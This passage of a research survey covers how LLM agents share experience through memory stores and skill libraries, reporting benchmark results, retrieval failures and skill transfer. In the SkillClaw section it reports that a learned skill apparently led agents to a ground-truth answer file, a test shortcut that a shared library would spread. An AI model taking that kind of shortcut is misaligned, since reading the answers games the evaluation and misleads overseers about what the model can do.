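| | GAIA, Qwen3-Next-80B | GAIA, GPT-5.6 Luna | ALFWorld, Qwen3.8-27B | MBPP (short programs), Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 27.6 | 48.2 | 84.7 | 50.0 |
| Agent KB | 28.9 | 46.5 | 88.3 | 50.0 |
| XferAgent | 29.6 | 52.2 | 88.7 | 53.3 |

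XferAgent did best throughout, but its lead over Agent KB in ALFWorld is a single task. The GPT-5.6 Luna column is the most informative, because there all five rival memory systems that Li and colleagues tested, including Agent KB, scored below the same agent with no memory. Li and colleagues adapted the rival systems themselves, and their version of Agent KB may not be as good as the original. Even so, the results show that a database of other agents' experience can make a strong model perform worse.

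It is harder to say how far to trust XferAgent's own gain of 12 questions out of 301. When Li and colleagues varied two of its settings on a set of 45 questions, the score ranged from 21 to 26. The changes did not affect which entries the agent received, so that spread is noise. Noise is proportionally smaller with 301 questions, but a gain of 12 is not far above it.

A test with parts of the system switched off gives more direct evidence about sharing. With GPT-5.6 Luna on GAIA, an agent using only its private store scored 46.8%, lower than with no memory, while one using only the shared store scored 50.8%. The paper concludes that private experience contributed more, but these scores suggest the opposite.

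Li and colleagues also tested transfer between two agent systems, SmolAgents and OWL. One SmolAgents agent answered 60 questions using a shared store filled by two, four or eight agents, half from each system. Its accuracy, averaged over three levels of difficulty, rose from 40% to 47% to 55%. The researchers acknowledge that the larger groups also had more experience to share, since each contributor added experience from another 20 questions. To show that experience transfers between systems without much loss, they would have needed to compare the results with those from a group of the same size made up only of SmolAgents contributors.

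### Local, shared and hybrid stores

A group of agents doesn't have to keep everything in one place. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?*, compare three layouts in a memory system called LLMA-Mem:

- Local: each agent has a private store, and knowledge passes between agents only when they talk to each other during a task.
- Shared: all agents write to and read from one store.
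- Hybrid: each agent keeps the records of its own runs, and all of them share the general procedures that a model derives from those records.

The hybrid did worst when Wu and colleagues ran teams of agents through a long series of coding tasks with Qwen3-32B. They scored both the finished work and the communication within the team on scales of 0 to 100. The long-run average was 49.4 with local stores, 48.6 with a shared store, 48.0 without any memory and 46.9 with the hybrid. They attribute the result to the division of labor. One agent plans, another writes code and another debugs, so what one of them learns may be the wrong advice for the others.

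These differences are small and come from one model in one environment. They seem to conflict with XferAgent, where the shared store alone beat the private one. This may be because XferAgent's agents all did the same job on different questions, whereas agents in a coding team have different jobs. Thousands of instances of one coding agent, each fixing bugs in similar software, would be closer to XferAgent's setup.

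Wu and colleagues also varied the size of the team on 16 research tasks. Larger teams usually had a higher long-run average, but with Claude Sonnet 4.5, five agents did slightly better than seven (62.6 and 62.2), and with Qwen3-32B, three did slightly better than five (59.2 and 58.5). Gaps this small on 16 tasks could easily be chance, so they are weak evidence that a larger team can learn less well. The evidence on token use is much stronger. Going from one agent to seven multiplied the tokens per task by five to seven, while the average score for the finished work with Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 77.1 to 78.2. More agents gather more experience, but when a team works on one task together, most of the extra tokens don't improve the work.

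### Why a shared record is not instantly known

Other instances can't use a discovery until it reaches the database. Kim and colleagues' system adds a run only after the run has succeeded and the current batch of tasks is complete. If the billing instance takes three hours to finish its job, the instance that started a minute later will have found the ledger database on its own long before the entry appears.

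An agent can avoid that wait by recording each discovery immediately, which leaves only the delay in the database itself. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) measured this delay in MemClaw, a commercial memory service from Caura.ai, where three of them work. Half of the writes took less than 1.8 seconds, but the slowest 1% took more than 19 seconds. After a write finished, other agents could find the new fact at their first search, which typically took another 0.8 seconds, though the researchers timed the search on only eight facts. A fact therefore usually became available to the whole group within about three seconds.

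According to *Cross-agent memory sharing*, a developer guide from the database company Neo4j, agents with a common store may still have different information in context because they query different subsets of it, cache results, or read before the store has finished processing a write.

In a small MemClaw experiment, Margalit and colleagues had three agents each search for 40 facts that another agent had stored, using each fact's own wording as the query. The agents found the fact in 117 of 120 searches. In the other three, the fact was in the database, but too many similar entries ranked above it. An agent that doesn't know what it is looking for will write a worse query.

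Further problems arise when several agents write at once. In a test with pairs of contradictory facts, MemClaw rejected 206 of 400 writes as near-duplicates, partly because the test sentences were so similar. Real corrections are often just as similar to the facts they replace, so a duplicate filter can block an update from "The billing service runs in Frankfurt" to "The billing service runs in Dublin". When MemClaw accepted both facts, it marked the older one as outdated within about six seconds. An agent that searched before then could have received either fact.

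Chip designers settled comparable questions decades ago with consistency models, which are exact rules for when and in what order one processor's writes become visible to the others. In March 2026, Yu, Ni and colleagues argued in *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* that agent memory had no equivalent. They expect the problem to be harder for agents than for hardware, because two notes can conflict in meaning without touching the same record. By June, the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) had cited a machine-checked study by Khan that sets out a first formal hierarchy of such rules for groups of agents.

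Caching is the hardest of these problems to fix, because an agent's context window acts as a cache and keeps the old text after the original changes. In *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, Liu, Fang and Qian (2026) tested agents on 40 questions about a folder of documents. As soon as an agent had read a key sentence, a program changed that sentence in the file. Three recent models answered 20, 15 and 24 questions correctly, judged by the changed files. Each answered all 40 correctly when the files stayed the same.

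An alert that the file had changed helped only partly, raising the scores to 26, 23 and 31 out of 40. Requiring the agents to look at the exact changes before answering raised the scores to 36, 31 and 38, but used at least 60% more tokens than running them without intervention. Liu and colleagues' own system, Concord, replaces or removes the outdated text in the context window before the model's next call, and with it all three models answered all 40 correctly. Every change in the test mattered by design, which makes the problem look more common than it is in ordinary work. Concord also depends on a program that can monitor the source of each piece of text, and it can't undo code that the agent has already written from the old version.

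## Skill libraries

An agent that retrieves part of an old trajectory still has to work out which steps mattered. A skill saves it that work because its author has already turned the steps into a procedure. But people wrote most of the skills now in use, and an agent's success with those shows only that it can follow good instructions. To test whether agents share experience, researchers have to study skills that agents learned from their own runs.

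### What a skill contains and how an agent loads it

A skill is a folder with one required file, SKILL.md. The file begins with a header that gives the skill's name and a short description of what it is for. Below the header come instructions in ordinary language. The folder can also hold scripts for the agent to run and reference documents for it to consult. A SKILL.md for the billing software might look like this (an invented example):

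```
---
name: billing-tests
description: Start the services that the billing tests need.
  Load before running or debugging any billing test.
---
# Running the billing tests

1. Run scripts/start_services.sh. It starts the ledger database,
   waits until it accepts connections, then starts the rest.
2. Test the module you changed first, then run the full suite.
3. If a test reports "connection refused", run the script again
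   before changing any code.

For what each service does, see references/services.md.
```

Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, describe how an agent loads such a folder in stages:

1. When the session starts, the agent sees only the name and description of each installed skill.
2. If it judges that a skill would help with the task, it reads the full instructions.
3. It opens the reference files and runs the scripts when it needs them. As Alzubi, Provenzano and colleagues (2026) note in *EvoSkill*, a script can run without its code ever entering the context window.

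This design reduces the amount of reading that makes long memory files a poor place for specialized knowledge. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined about 767,000 public skills and found that a typical SKILL.md has about 1,200 tokens. Loading a hundred of them in full would take 120,000 tokens. If each name and description takes 50 tokens, the agent can start with 5,000 and load another 1,200 for each skill it opens. An agent that never works on billing reads only the name and short description of the billing skill.

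The drawback is that even the best instructions are useless if the skill's description doesn't lead the agent to open the file. Choosing the right skill also gets harder as a library grows to thousands.

### From Minecraft programs to a common format

Skill libraries for language-model agents go back to Voyager, an agent that Wang, Xie and colleagues built in 2023 to play the video game Minecraft. Voyager worked out every skill in its library by playing. According to *SoK*, a survey of agent skills (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), one part of the system proposed increasingly hard tasks, and when the agent succeeded at a new one, its solution became a candidate for the library. Voyager stored each skill as a program, and later searched for programs whose descriptions resembled the task at hand.

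Anthropic introduced the Agent Skills format in October 2025. Each skill is a folder built around written instructions, code is optional, and the model chooses which skill to use. Competing agents such as Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode can all load the same folders. Li and colleagues counted 37,000 public skills in January 2026 and about two million a few months later, although a skill that appears in several sources counts more than once. Of the skills they could download, 60% contained only a SKILL.md file.

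With this growth, the source of the knowledge changed. Voyager's library held what an agent had learned, but Alzubi and colleagues observe that people write most of today's skills by hand.

### What skills written by people add

SkillsBench, Li and colleagues' benchmark, measures how much such skills help. Its current version has 87 tasks in eight fields, including finance, cybersecurity and natural science. Each task comes with human-written skills and automatic tests that check whether the agent succeeded. The skills must explain how to solve a type of problem without giving away the answer to the specific task. The task instructions never mention the skills, so the agent has to notice them itself.

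The researchers ran 18 combinations of model and agent program, with three attempts at each task. The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4 to 26 percentage points.

In one task, agents had to use river flow records to identify stations at risk of flooding. Without a skill, they used simple thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and they passed 1.9% of the time. The skill specified the log-Pearson type III distribution, which US government hydrologists use, and gave the function calls to fit it. With the skill, the pass rate rose to 68.5%. This distribution was probably in the models' training data, but the agents didn't use it without the skill.

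Skills helped most in fields where general training covers the procedures poorly. The gain was 29 points in natural science, compared with 12 in software engineering and 10 in mathematics. On 13 of the 87 tasks, skills lowered the average pass rate, often because they prescribed an elaborate method where a simple one would have worked. Tasks with one to three skills gained 18 or 19 points, while those with four or more gained only 10.

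The average gain overstates how much an ordinary skill helps with an ordinary task, because reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and Li and colleagues chose skills from the top quarter for quality. The benchmark's skills average 10.1 on their 12-point quality scale, compared with 6.2 for public skills.

SkillsBench shows that agents can find a good written procedure and apply it. These are the last two steps in turning one instance's discovery into another's success. People wrote the procedures, so the result does not show whether agents can write equally useful ones.

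### Skills that a model writes before it tries the task

For three of the 18 combinations, Li and colleagues added a condition in which the model wrote the skills. One session, the creator, read the task and wrote skills for it but was told not to solve it. A new session, the solver, then attempted the task with only those skills.

| Agent and model | No skills | Self-generated skills | Skills written by people |
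|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Skills written by people raised scores by 18 to 25 points, and self-generated skills lowered them by 8 to 12. In the benchmark's first version, whose results Jiang and colleagues cite, curated skills produced a similar average gain (16.2 points), but self-generated ones lowered scores by only 1.3 points.

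Like the agents that generated memory files in the ETH Zurich study, the creators wrote before doing any of the work, so they could record only what the solver already knew or could find out for itself. Because they had very little experience to pass on, the result isn't evidence that agents can't pass on experience.

Li and colleagues read through a sample of the runs to find out why the scores fell. In Claude Code, the creator and the solver shared one run, and on one task the creator's work took up the run before the solver had produced anything. Some skills also contained confident mistakes. For a task about the mass of a scanned object, the creator wrote that the coordinates were in millimeters and supplied a script that converted them. Both solver runs used the script without question and were off by a factor of a thousand. The human-written skill contained the opposite instruction.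 (The benchmark's test has since changed to accept the millimeter reading as well, so this example is less clear-cut than it looks.)

In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini CLI runs in the sample, the solver never opened or mentioned the skills, and unopened skills can't lower an agent's score by 11 points. Missing runs explain at most one point of the loss for Codex and three for Gemini CLI. Unless the sampled runs were unusual, something else about how this condition was run must have lowered the scores, so the size of the loss is less reliable than its direction.

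### Skills that agents learn by trial and error

A skill can contain experience only if someone tries the task first. In *Skill∞*, a model does this systematically. It starts with a skill that has no specific knowledge in it, and a "meta agent", which runs on the same model as the agent that will use the skill, improves it in rounds:

1. It has an agent attempt training tasks with the current skill and reads the trajectories, along with the tests and reference solutions for those tasks.
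2. It writes down what went wrong, the change it proposes, the effect it expects, and a result that would prove it wrong.
3. It makes one or two new versions of the skill and has an agent try each on validation tasks. Nobody tells that agent to open the skill, so a poor description counts against a version.
4. A separate reviewer, who hasn't seen the meta agent's reasoning, rejects versions that change nothing of substance, can't work as written, or never get opened.
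5. The meta agent chooses which version to keep and whether to continue, up to a limit of four new versions per skill.

One task was to export the parts of a 3D scene as separate files. With the starting skill, the agent failed every test run. The trajectory of a training run showed that the agent had exported all 60 individual parts correctly but got a file combining several parts wrong, because it had ignored parts in nested groups and left out the positions of the groups themselves. The meta agent added a script that handles both, and with the new skill the agent passed all five test runs. A model asked only to write a skill would be unlikely to produce that script, because the need for it became apparent only when an export failed.

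Tao and colleagues tested the method on 83 SkillsBench tasks with GPT-6 Luna in Codex. The two rows for Skill∞ differ in the instructions the meta agent followed. These instructions are themselves a skill, which the meta agent had improved using the same procedure.

| Skills | Where the knowledge came from | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45.5% |
| Self-generated | The model, before attempting the task | 42.9% |
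| Anthropic's skill-creator | The model's drafts and its own checks | 48.0% |
| SkillEvolver, an earlier method | Two rounds of trial and revision | 54.5% |
| Skill∞, original instructions | Trial and revision, up to four new versions | 55.9% |
| Written by people | Human experts | 56.4% |
| Skill∞, improved instructions | Trial and revision, up to four new versions | 60.7% |

The methods that test and revise a skill on training tasks do about as well as people or better, while the other two automatic methods score close to what agents get with no skills. The improved instructions mainly made the meta agent stricter about evidence. A new version that only tied with the old one had to show progress on the failure it was meant to fix, and the share of ties the meta agent accepted fell from 83% to 54%.

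Skill∞'s lead over human-written skills is less secure than its lead over no skills. The benchmark's contributors wrote their skills independently of the tasks, often drawing on earlier work in their field. The meta agent, however, could read the tests and solutions for its training tasks, and it produced a separate skill for each of the 83 tasks. The more closely the training tasks resemble the test tasks, the less reliably the score predicts performance on new problems. Much of the lead also comes from five mathematics tasks, where Skill∞ scored 92% and human-written skills scored 40%. On the other 78 tasks, the difference is about one task. But Skill∞ still led when Tao and colleagues changed the model or the agent program, by 5.3 and 3.6 points respectively, and mathematics accounted for less of the lead.

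Optimizing one skill took 8.7 million input tokens on average, most of them repeated text that a provider can process more cheaply. Using that many tokens is reasonable for a procedure that thousands of sessions will run, but it would be wasteful for the ledger discovery, which fits in a sentence.

*CoEvoSkills* (Zhang, Fan et al., 2026) reports an even larger gain from trial and revision, on an 85-task version of the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 30.6% of tasks without skills, 53.5% with human-written skills and 71.1% with skills it wrote and revised itself. Its first drafts worked no better than having no skills, but the pass rate reached 44% after two rounds of revision and 63% after three.

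However, the model revised each skill on the same task that was later used for scoring, and was told up to five times whether its current version had passed the hidden tests. The 71.1% therefore measures how well a new instance repeats a task that earlier instances have already worked on. This kind of learning is narrow, but it is the kind the second billing instance needs.

### Reuse on other tasks and by other models

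A skill that works only for the task that produced it is useless until that task comes up again. Alzubi and colleagues tested a skill from their EvoSkill system on a different benchmark. In EvoSkill, one agent attempts questions, another studies its failures alongside the correct answers and proposes a skill, and a third writes the skill. The system keeps the sets of skills that score best on separate validation questions.

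On SealQA, a set of 111 questions for which web searches return conflicting or unhelpful results, EvoSkill raised the accuracy of Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 from 26.6% to 38.7%. One of the skills it learned makes the agent consider other interpretations of the question and check several sources before answering. The researchers then used this skill, unchanged, on 128 questions from BrowseComp, another benchmark of hard web searches. Accuracy rose from 43.5% to 48.8%, but this is a gain of only about seven correct answers in a single run and could be due to chance.

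This skill is easy to reuse because it contains almost nothing specific to SealQA. "Keep searching" is good advice for most research questions, and a person could have written it without seeing any of the failures. The ledger discovery, by contrast, is hard to guess but useless outside the billing software. Even a change of purpose can stop a skill from transferring. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a skill for reading PDF files, developed in one professional role, hurt performance in another. One role needed the text for executive summaries and the other needed it as data.

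Moving a skill to another model usually works better than moving it to another kind of task. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, skills that Claude Opus 4.6 developed raised GPT-5.2 from 29.6% to 65.0%, close to the 69.8% it reached with its own skills. Five other models gained between 36 and 44 points. The same holds for robots. In *Explore, Execute, Evolve* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol controlled a robot on six easy tasks, and skills from GPT-6 Astra raised its successes from 4 to 21 out of 30 attempts.

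Such gains aren't guaranteed. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) tested an agent called Hermes with skills from three other agents. Hermes's score rose from 37% to 52% with one set and to 46% with another, but stayed at 37% with skills from Codex.

*SKILL-KD* (Shi, Dou and colleagues, 2026) examines what makes one model's experience useful to another. It pairs a weak "student" with a stronger "teacher". When the student fails a training task, the teacher attempts the same task. A third agent compares the two trajectories and writes a rule, and the student tries again with the rule in its context. If the student still fails, the third agent rewrites the rule, up to three times in all. A rule enters the library only after the student succeeds with it.

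The following results are for Qwen3.5-4B, a very small model, with Qwen3.7-plus as the teacher. Each score is an average over five benchmarks, on test questions not used in training.

| Source of the rules | Average score | Rules in the library |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 43.5 | 0 |
| The teacher's trajectories alone | 58.3 | 80 |
| The student's failures alone | 60.1 | 96 |
| Both, compared once | 59.0 | 85 |
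| Both, with rules tested on the student and rewritten | 66.8 | 38 |

All the libraries helped a lot, but access to a better model's runs added nothing by itself. Rules from the teacher alone did slightly worse than rules from the student's own failures, probably because the teacher's runs don't lead to warnings about mistakes it never makes. The improvement came from testing each rule on the model that would use it. The full method also lets the writing agent look up why earlier rules exist before changing them, and the average fell to 58.7 without this feature. A larger student with a teacher from a different company improved from 57.9 to 74.6. Shi and colleagues ran each test only once, but the gains over no rules are too large to be noise.

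Identical copies should have less of this problem, because the writer and the reader tend to make the same mistakes. GPT-5.2's advantage of about five points with its own skills fits that explanation. So do the experiments in *From Trajectories to Differentiated Skills* (2026), where models gained from each other's skills but more from skills developed on the model using them.

### Pooling what many agents learn

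Most of these experiments follow a single line of learning, in which one agent or a pair improves a skill and others then use it. The claim that all copies know what any copy learns, however, is about many agents learning different things at the same time.

Alzubi and colleagues ran EvoSkill three times on questions about US Treasury documents, with different amounts of training data. The agent answered 60.6% of the questions correctly without skills and between 63.4% and 65.8% with the skills from any one run. With the skills from all three runs in one library, it reached 67.9%. The skills complemented one another because each run had produced skills for different kinds of failure, such as misreading a neighboring table cell. However, the combined library beat the best single run by only four or five questions, in one evaluation.

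*SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing the claim under realistic conditions. It simulated eight users over six days, each with an agent running on Qwen3-Max. During the day, the agents worked on tasks and the system recorded their trajectories. At night, a model grouped the trajectories by the skill used, compared the successes with the failures, and decided whether to revise the skill, write a new one or change nothing. Revisions that passed a trial reached all eight agents the next morning.

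Scores rose in all four categories of tasks that Ma and colleagues report. Their log of nightly decisions shows, however, that some of the increases came on days when the skills had not changed:

| Category | Day 1 | Day 6 | Rise without any change in skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social interaction | 54.0% | 60.3% | 0 points |
| Search and retrieval | 22.7% | 34.6% | 4.6 points |
| Creative synthesis | 11.6% | 21.8% | 0 points |
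| Safety and alignment | 24.0% | 32.0% | 8.0 points |

On those nights the system retested the existing skills, got a higher score and kept it. If the same skills can score 8 points higher on a second try, some of the 6- to 10-point gains that did follow a new skill may also be noise. Because the system kept only the best result so far, its scores could never fall. The experiment also had no comparison group of agents that learned alone, so it can't show how much the pooling contributed.

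At least one of the improvements may have been a shortcut, which a shared library would pass on as readily as a real technique. In a task that asked agents to locate objects in images, the revised skill helped them find a file called gt_boxes.json, and "gt" commonly stands for "ground truth", meaning the correct answers.

Ma and colleagues also tested agents on three simple requests before and after one round of learning. The score for saving a report rose from 28% to 100%, because the agents had been missing only the required location and format. The score for working out deadlines, which takes more judgment, rose from 41% to 48%.

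## Finding and using the right stored entry

An agent can have the billing-tests skill installed and still waste forty minutes on the ledger database because it never opens the skill file. SkillsBench makes this less likely by installing only the skills that people wrote for each task. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) took 84 SkillsBench tasks and made those skills progressively harder to access.

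### From forced loading to 34,000 skills

The researchers collected 34,198 public skills and compared six conditions, with three runs per task:

- Forced loading: the agent has the task's own skills and instructions to load all of them.
- Free choice: the agent has the same skills and decides which to load.
- Distractors: the researchers add other skills from the collection, for a total of five.
- Search, right skills present: the agent searches the whole collection, which now includes the task's own skills, and gets five.
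- Search, right skills absent: the agent does the same, but the collection doesn't contain the task's own skills.
- No skills.

The table gives results for five of these conditions, in percent. "Loaded" is the share of runs in which the agent opened at least one skill.

| Condition | Claude Opus 4.6: passed | Loaded | Kimi K2.5: passed | Loaded | Qwen3.5: passed | Loaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
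| Forced loading | 55.4 | forced | 38.5 | forced | 41.2 | forced |
| Free choice | 51.2 | 62.2 | 38.9 | 86.1 | 31.6 | 73.8 |
| Search, right skills present | 40.1 | 44.4 | 33.5 | 69.7 | 26.7 | 65.5 |
| Search, right skills absent | 38.4 | 16.3 | 19.8 | 37.7 | 19.7 | 54.8 |
| No skills | 35.4 | – | 21.8 | – | 20.5 | – |

With distractors, Claude's pass rate was 43.5% and Qwen's was 33.7%. Claude's rate fell almost 8 points from the free-choice condition, its largest drop between any two neighboring conditions. The right skills were unchanged, but the share of runs in which Claude loaded all of them fell from 49% to 31%.

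With forced loading, Claude scored 20 points higher than with no skills. When it had to search for skills, it gained less than 5 points, losing more than three-quarters of the benefit even though the right skills were still in the collection. Qwen lost 70% of its gain and Kimi lost 30%. Part of the loss came from poor search results. A single search using the task description returned 47% of the right skills in the top five results, and letting Claude rephrase its queries and inspect the results raised this only to 66%.

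Once the right skills were gone, Claude scored 3 points above its no-skills baseline, and the other two models scored slightly below theirs. With about 250 runs per condition, gaps this small could be due to chance.

Loading skills more often did not reliably help. When free to choose, Qwen opened skills in more runs than Claude but gained less from them (11 points, compared with 16). In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues had each agent try the task with the skills it had found, write a better set based on that attempt, and then start again with the new set. When the collection included the right skills, Claude's loading rate rose from 44% to 72% and its pass rate from 40% to 48%. Kimi's loading rate rose from 70% to 95%, but its pass rate fell from 34% to 27%. When the right skills were absent, Claude loaded skills nearly four times as often as before and scored about the same. Even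 Claude's 8-point gain may come partly from the practice attempt, which the agents in the other conditions didn't get.

### Why agents don't look

An agent searches a store only if it has reason to expect a relevant entry. In an example from *Keep It InMind* (2026), a user asks about lilies, and their stored history mentions a cat. Lilies are toxic to cats, but a search about lilies won't return the note about the cat because the two texts have nothing in common. The agent would have to identify cats as one of the many things lilies might endanger, then search for a cat. In *Knowing the Store* (2026), a user plans a Saturday hike and later cancels it. An agent that finds the plan has no obvious reason to search for a cancellation.

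The ledger discovery could go unread for the same reason. An agent with failing tests will search for the error message, so it may miss an entry that mentions only the fix, "start the ledger database". The billing-tests skill avoids this because its description names the situation in which an agent needs it.

*Skill-Use* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents open a skill when they can see only its name and a short description, using 177 tasks and 79 real skills. GPT-5.5 opened the right skill in 97% of runs in both Claude Code and Codex. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 32% of runs in Claude Code and 65% in Codex, so the program around the model matters too. Putting the whole skill into the agent's instructions mostly helped models that had often failed to open it. It made little difference to how well they followed the skill once they had it.

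Some descriptions are accurate but don't help an agent decide whether to open an entry. *mimeo* (2026) describes skills made from the public work of well-known computer scientists. When these were available on demand for four tasks, agents opened them in only 5 of 16 runs. A faithful description of a scientist's research agenda doesn't look relevant to a code review.

Telling agents to open skills more readily leads them to open skills they don't need. Han and colleagues wrote 53 tasks that shared a topic with a skill but didn't need its procedure. The models that made the best use of skills on tasks that called for them also tended to open skills on these 53 tasks.

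### Near misses and the size of the library

A search by similarity returns the closest entries in the store, even if none of them is close. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) examined a memory system with no minimum similarity. Before the store contained anything about a new kind of task, the system always gave the agent entries from other kinds of task. Requiring a minimum score would help only a little, because the scores for related and unrelated tasks overlap. Queries on different topics within one database task had similarity scores of 0.60 to 0.64 with their nearest match, and queries from different tasks had scores of 0.56 to 0.63. Rerankers like those of Kim and colleagues are one remedy.

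Near misses become more common as a library grows. Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini lists of 5 to 200 skill descriptions and had them choose the right one for a task. Accuracy was above 90% with up to 20 skills and about 20% with 200. This curve fits the results well:

accuracy ≈ α / (1 + (N/κ)^γ)

Here N is the number of skills and α, about 97%, is the accuracy with a small library. κ is the library size at which accuracy has halved, which was 84 for GPT-4o and 92 for GPT-4o-mini. The exponent γ sets how steeply accuracy falls, and was about 1.6 for GPT-4o and 1.7 for GPT-4o-mini.

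Similarity between skills probably explains much of this fall. Both models always chose correctly among 20 clearly different skills, but accuracy fell by 18 to 30 points when the library held ten pairs of similar skills, such as one that adds numbers and one that averages them. Li drew the libraries from a pool of 200 skills, with five variants in each of 40 categories, so the larger libraries had to contain more similar skills. The near-duplicates in a store that many copies of one model write to would also make the right entry harder to choose.

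Both models are old, and their numbers shouldn't be applied to current ones. Han and colleagues tested newer models with libraries of 1, 10, 20 and 30 skills. The share of runs in which the agent chose the right skill dropped between 1 and 10 skills, then changed little. When agents missed the right skill, they usually opened none and rarely picked a wrong one. *SkillBrowser* (2026) found that agents loaded the skill they needed less often as the number of descriptions grew, with the task and the skill held constant. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) cautions that the library size at which accuracy drops depends on the search method, the length of the descriptions and how much the skills overlap.

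A larger store is also more likely to contain something useful. In *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026), coding agents generally did better with more memories and with memories from more fields. The two results are compatible, because a new entry helps if it covers something new and interferes if it resembles an existing one. Sorting the library into categories can reduce the interference. Li had the model choose a category first and then a skill within it, which improved accuracy in large libraries.

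### Loading everything or searching

Loading the whole store removes the risk that a search will miss the right entry, and it works well when the store is small. Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, tested agents on tasks that depended on a fact from an earlier session, such as an agreed refund. When the fact had since changed, agents that reread all the earlier conversations succeeded in 95% to 100% of tasks, compared with 35% to 70% for those that searched for relevant passages. But each agent had at most five earlier conversations to reread. On the simplest customer-support tasks, rereading used about 2,900 tokens per task in total and cost 1.7 times as much as searching.

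Ren, Kang and Zhang (2026), in *SkillAlign*, compared the same choice for a library of 1,000 skills. Loading all of them takes 900,000 tokens, and loading the five most similar takes 4,700. These are the success rates on ALFWorld's household tasks:

| Skills in the context window | MiniMax M2.7 | GPT-5.3 Codex | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.7% | 89.3% | 73.6% |
| All 1,000 | 47.9% | 88.6% | 70.7% |
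| The five most similar | 73.6% | 92.9% | 80.7% |

The middle row may reflect truncated or rejected input as well as distraction, because 900,000 tokens can exceed a model's limit. *EconSkills* (2026) tested a library of only 50 skills on 360 tasks that involved finding economic data on the web. Agents solved 28.1% of the tasks with no skills, 11.4% with all 50 loaded and 28.3% with the five that a search returned. The search helped on the 150 tasks for which the library had a matching skill, but on the other 210, agents did worse with the retrieved skills than with none.

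This example uses invented figures to compare the tokens used to load entries with the tokens used to rediscover missing information. A store has 600 entries of 200 tokens each. Half of all sessions need one of these entries, and an agent that doesn't get the one it needs uses 300,000 tokens to rediscover the information. A search returns five entries and finds the right one 65% of the time. The 20 most frequently needed entries are enough for 60% of the sessions that need one, so a third option is to load those 20 in every session and search for the rest.

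| Method | Tokens loaded | Average tokens spent on rediscovery | Total per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load everything | 120,000 | 0 | 120,000 |
| Search | 1,000 | 0.5 × 0.35 × 300,000 = 52,500 | 53,500 |
| Load 20, search for the rest | 5,000 | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.35 × 300,000 = 21,000 | 26,000 |

Loading everything would beat plain search only if the store had fewer than about 270 entries. This threshold is generous because the example assumes that an agent never overlooks an entry among thousands of tokens of irrelevant text. The combined method does best because it relies on search only for rare needs. *Magnolia* (2026), an agent for computational chemistry, uses a similar arrangement. It always loads a small set of rules, opens skills on demand, and searches past project evidence with a limit on how much it can retrieve.

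### Entries that agents read but don't use

An agent can fail to use the right entry even when it is in the context window. In Mishra and Mishra's tasks with changed facts, the search returned the current value in 55 cases, and the agent acted on it in 30. In some of the other 25, it may have used the old value, which the search often returned as well. The automatic check missed a few uses that a human reader recognized, so the true share of ignored facts is probably somewhat below 45%.

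In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) damaged the entries agents read to test whether the agents use them. If an agent relies on an entry, damaging it should lower the agent's score. In one experiment, a team of agents running on Qwen3-235B solved 78.4% of ALFWorld tasks with both complete past runs and short lessons in context. Its success rate fell to 47.8% when the researchers replaced one set of relevant past runs with runs from unrelated tasks, but only to 77.6% when they replaced the lessons with meaningless characters. The pattern was much the same with other models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

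The agents may have preferred the fuller record when they had both, so Zhao and colleagues tested ReasoningBank, a memory system that supplies only lessons. Removing the lessons lowered the success rate on all four groups of website tasks, but replacing them with irrelevant text or random symbols made little difference. Most of the benefit therefore did not come from the lessons' content.

Agents can still use short lessons. One lesson in the study advises checking the exact name when search results are ambiguous, but a capable model does this anyway, so losing the lesson makes no difference. The ledger line contains a fact that the agent can't guess, and agents used short notes of that kind in Liu's text games. Zhao and colleagues also name vagueness as one cause. Another is that the models gave more weight to the current run than to the lessons.

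Agents can also follow a sound entry where it doesn't apply. Zhao and colleagues describe an agent that had to find the refund for a canceled order, including shipping. A lesson advised against opening an order's details if the total was already visible, so the agent took the wrong amount, $2,126.32, from the list of orders. Without the lessons, it opened the details of another order and found the right amount, $365.42. *Memory Transfer Learning* reports an agent that applied a routine for writing files in the language R to a C++ program. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) had a model classify 355 failures on tasks that an agent reliably solved without memory. The model attributed 86 of them to valid entries that the agent had misused or applied out of scope.

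Following a skill only partway can be worse than not using it. Even after opening the right skill, the best model in Han and colleagues' study carried out only 64% of the steps that the skill required. Runs that scored below about half for following the skill completed less of the task than the same model did without any skills. An agent that adopts a skill's tools or file format and then abandons the procedure can produce a result that meets neither the skill's requirements nor the user's request.

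A strong agent may not need the stored entry. *REM* (2026) gave five coding models the same kind of memory. The three weakest, which solved at most 31% of tasks alone, gained 1 to 4 points from a document about earlier work. The two strongest lost 2 to 9 points with every form of memory, and Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 47.5% to 39.4%. Better search would not have prevented these losses, because they remained when the researchers supplied an ideal document. Each model was run only once, but the results suggest that the text distracted the stronger models from bugs they would have found on their own.

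## Organization-wide skills and memory in commercial products

In most of the experiments above, researchers decided which agents could read an entry, but in a company this depends on the product's settings and the people who can change them.

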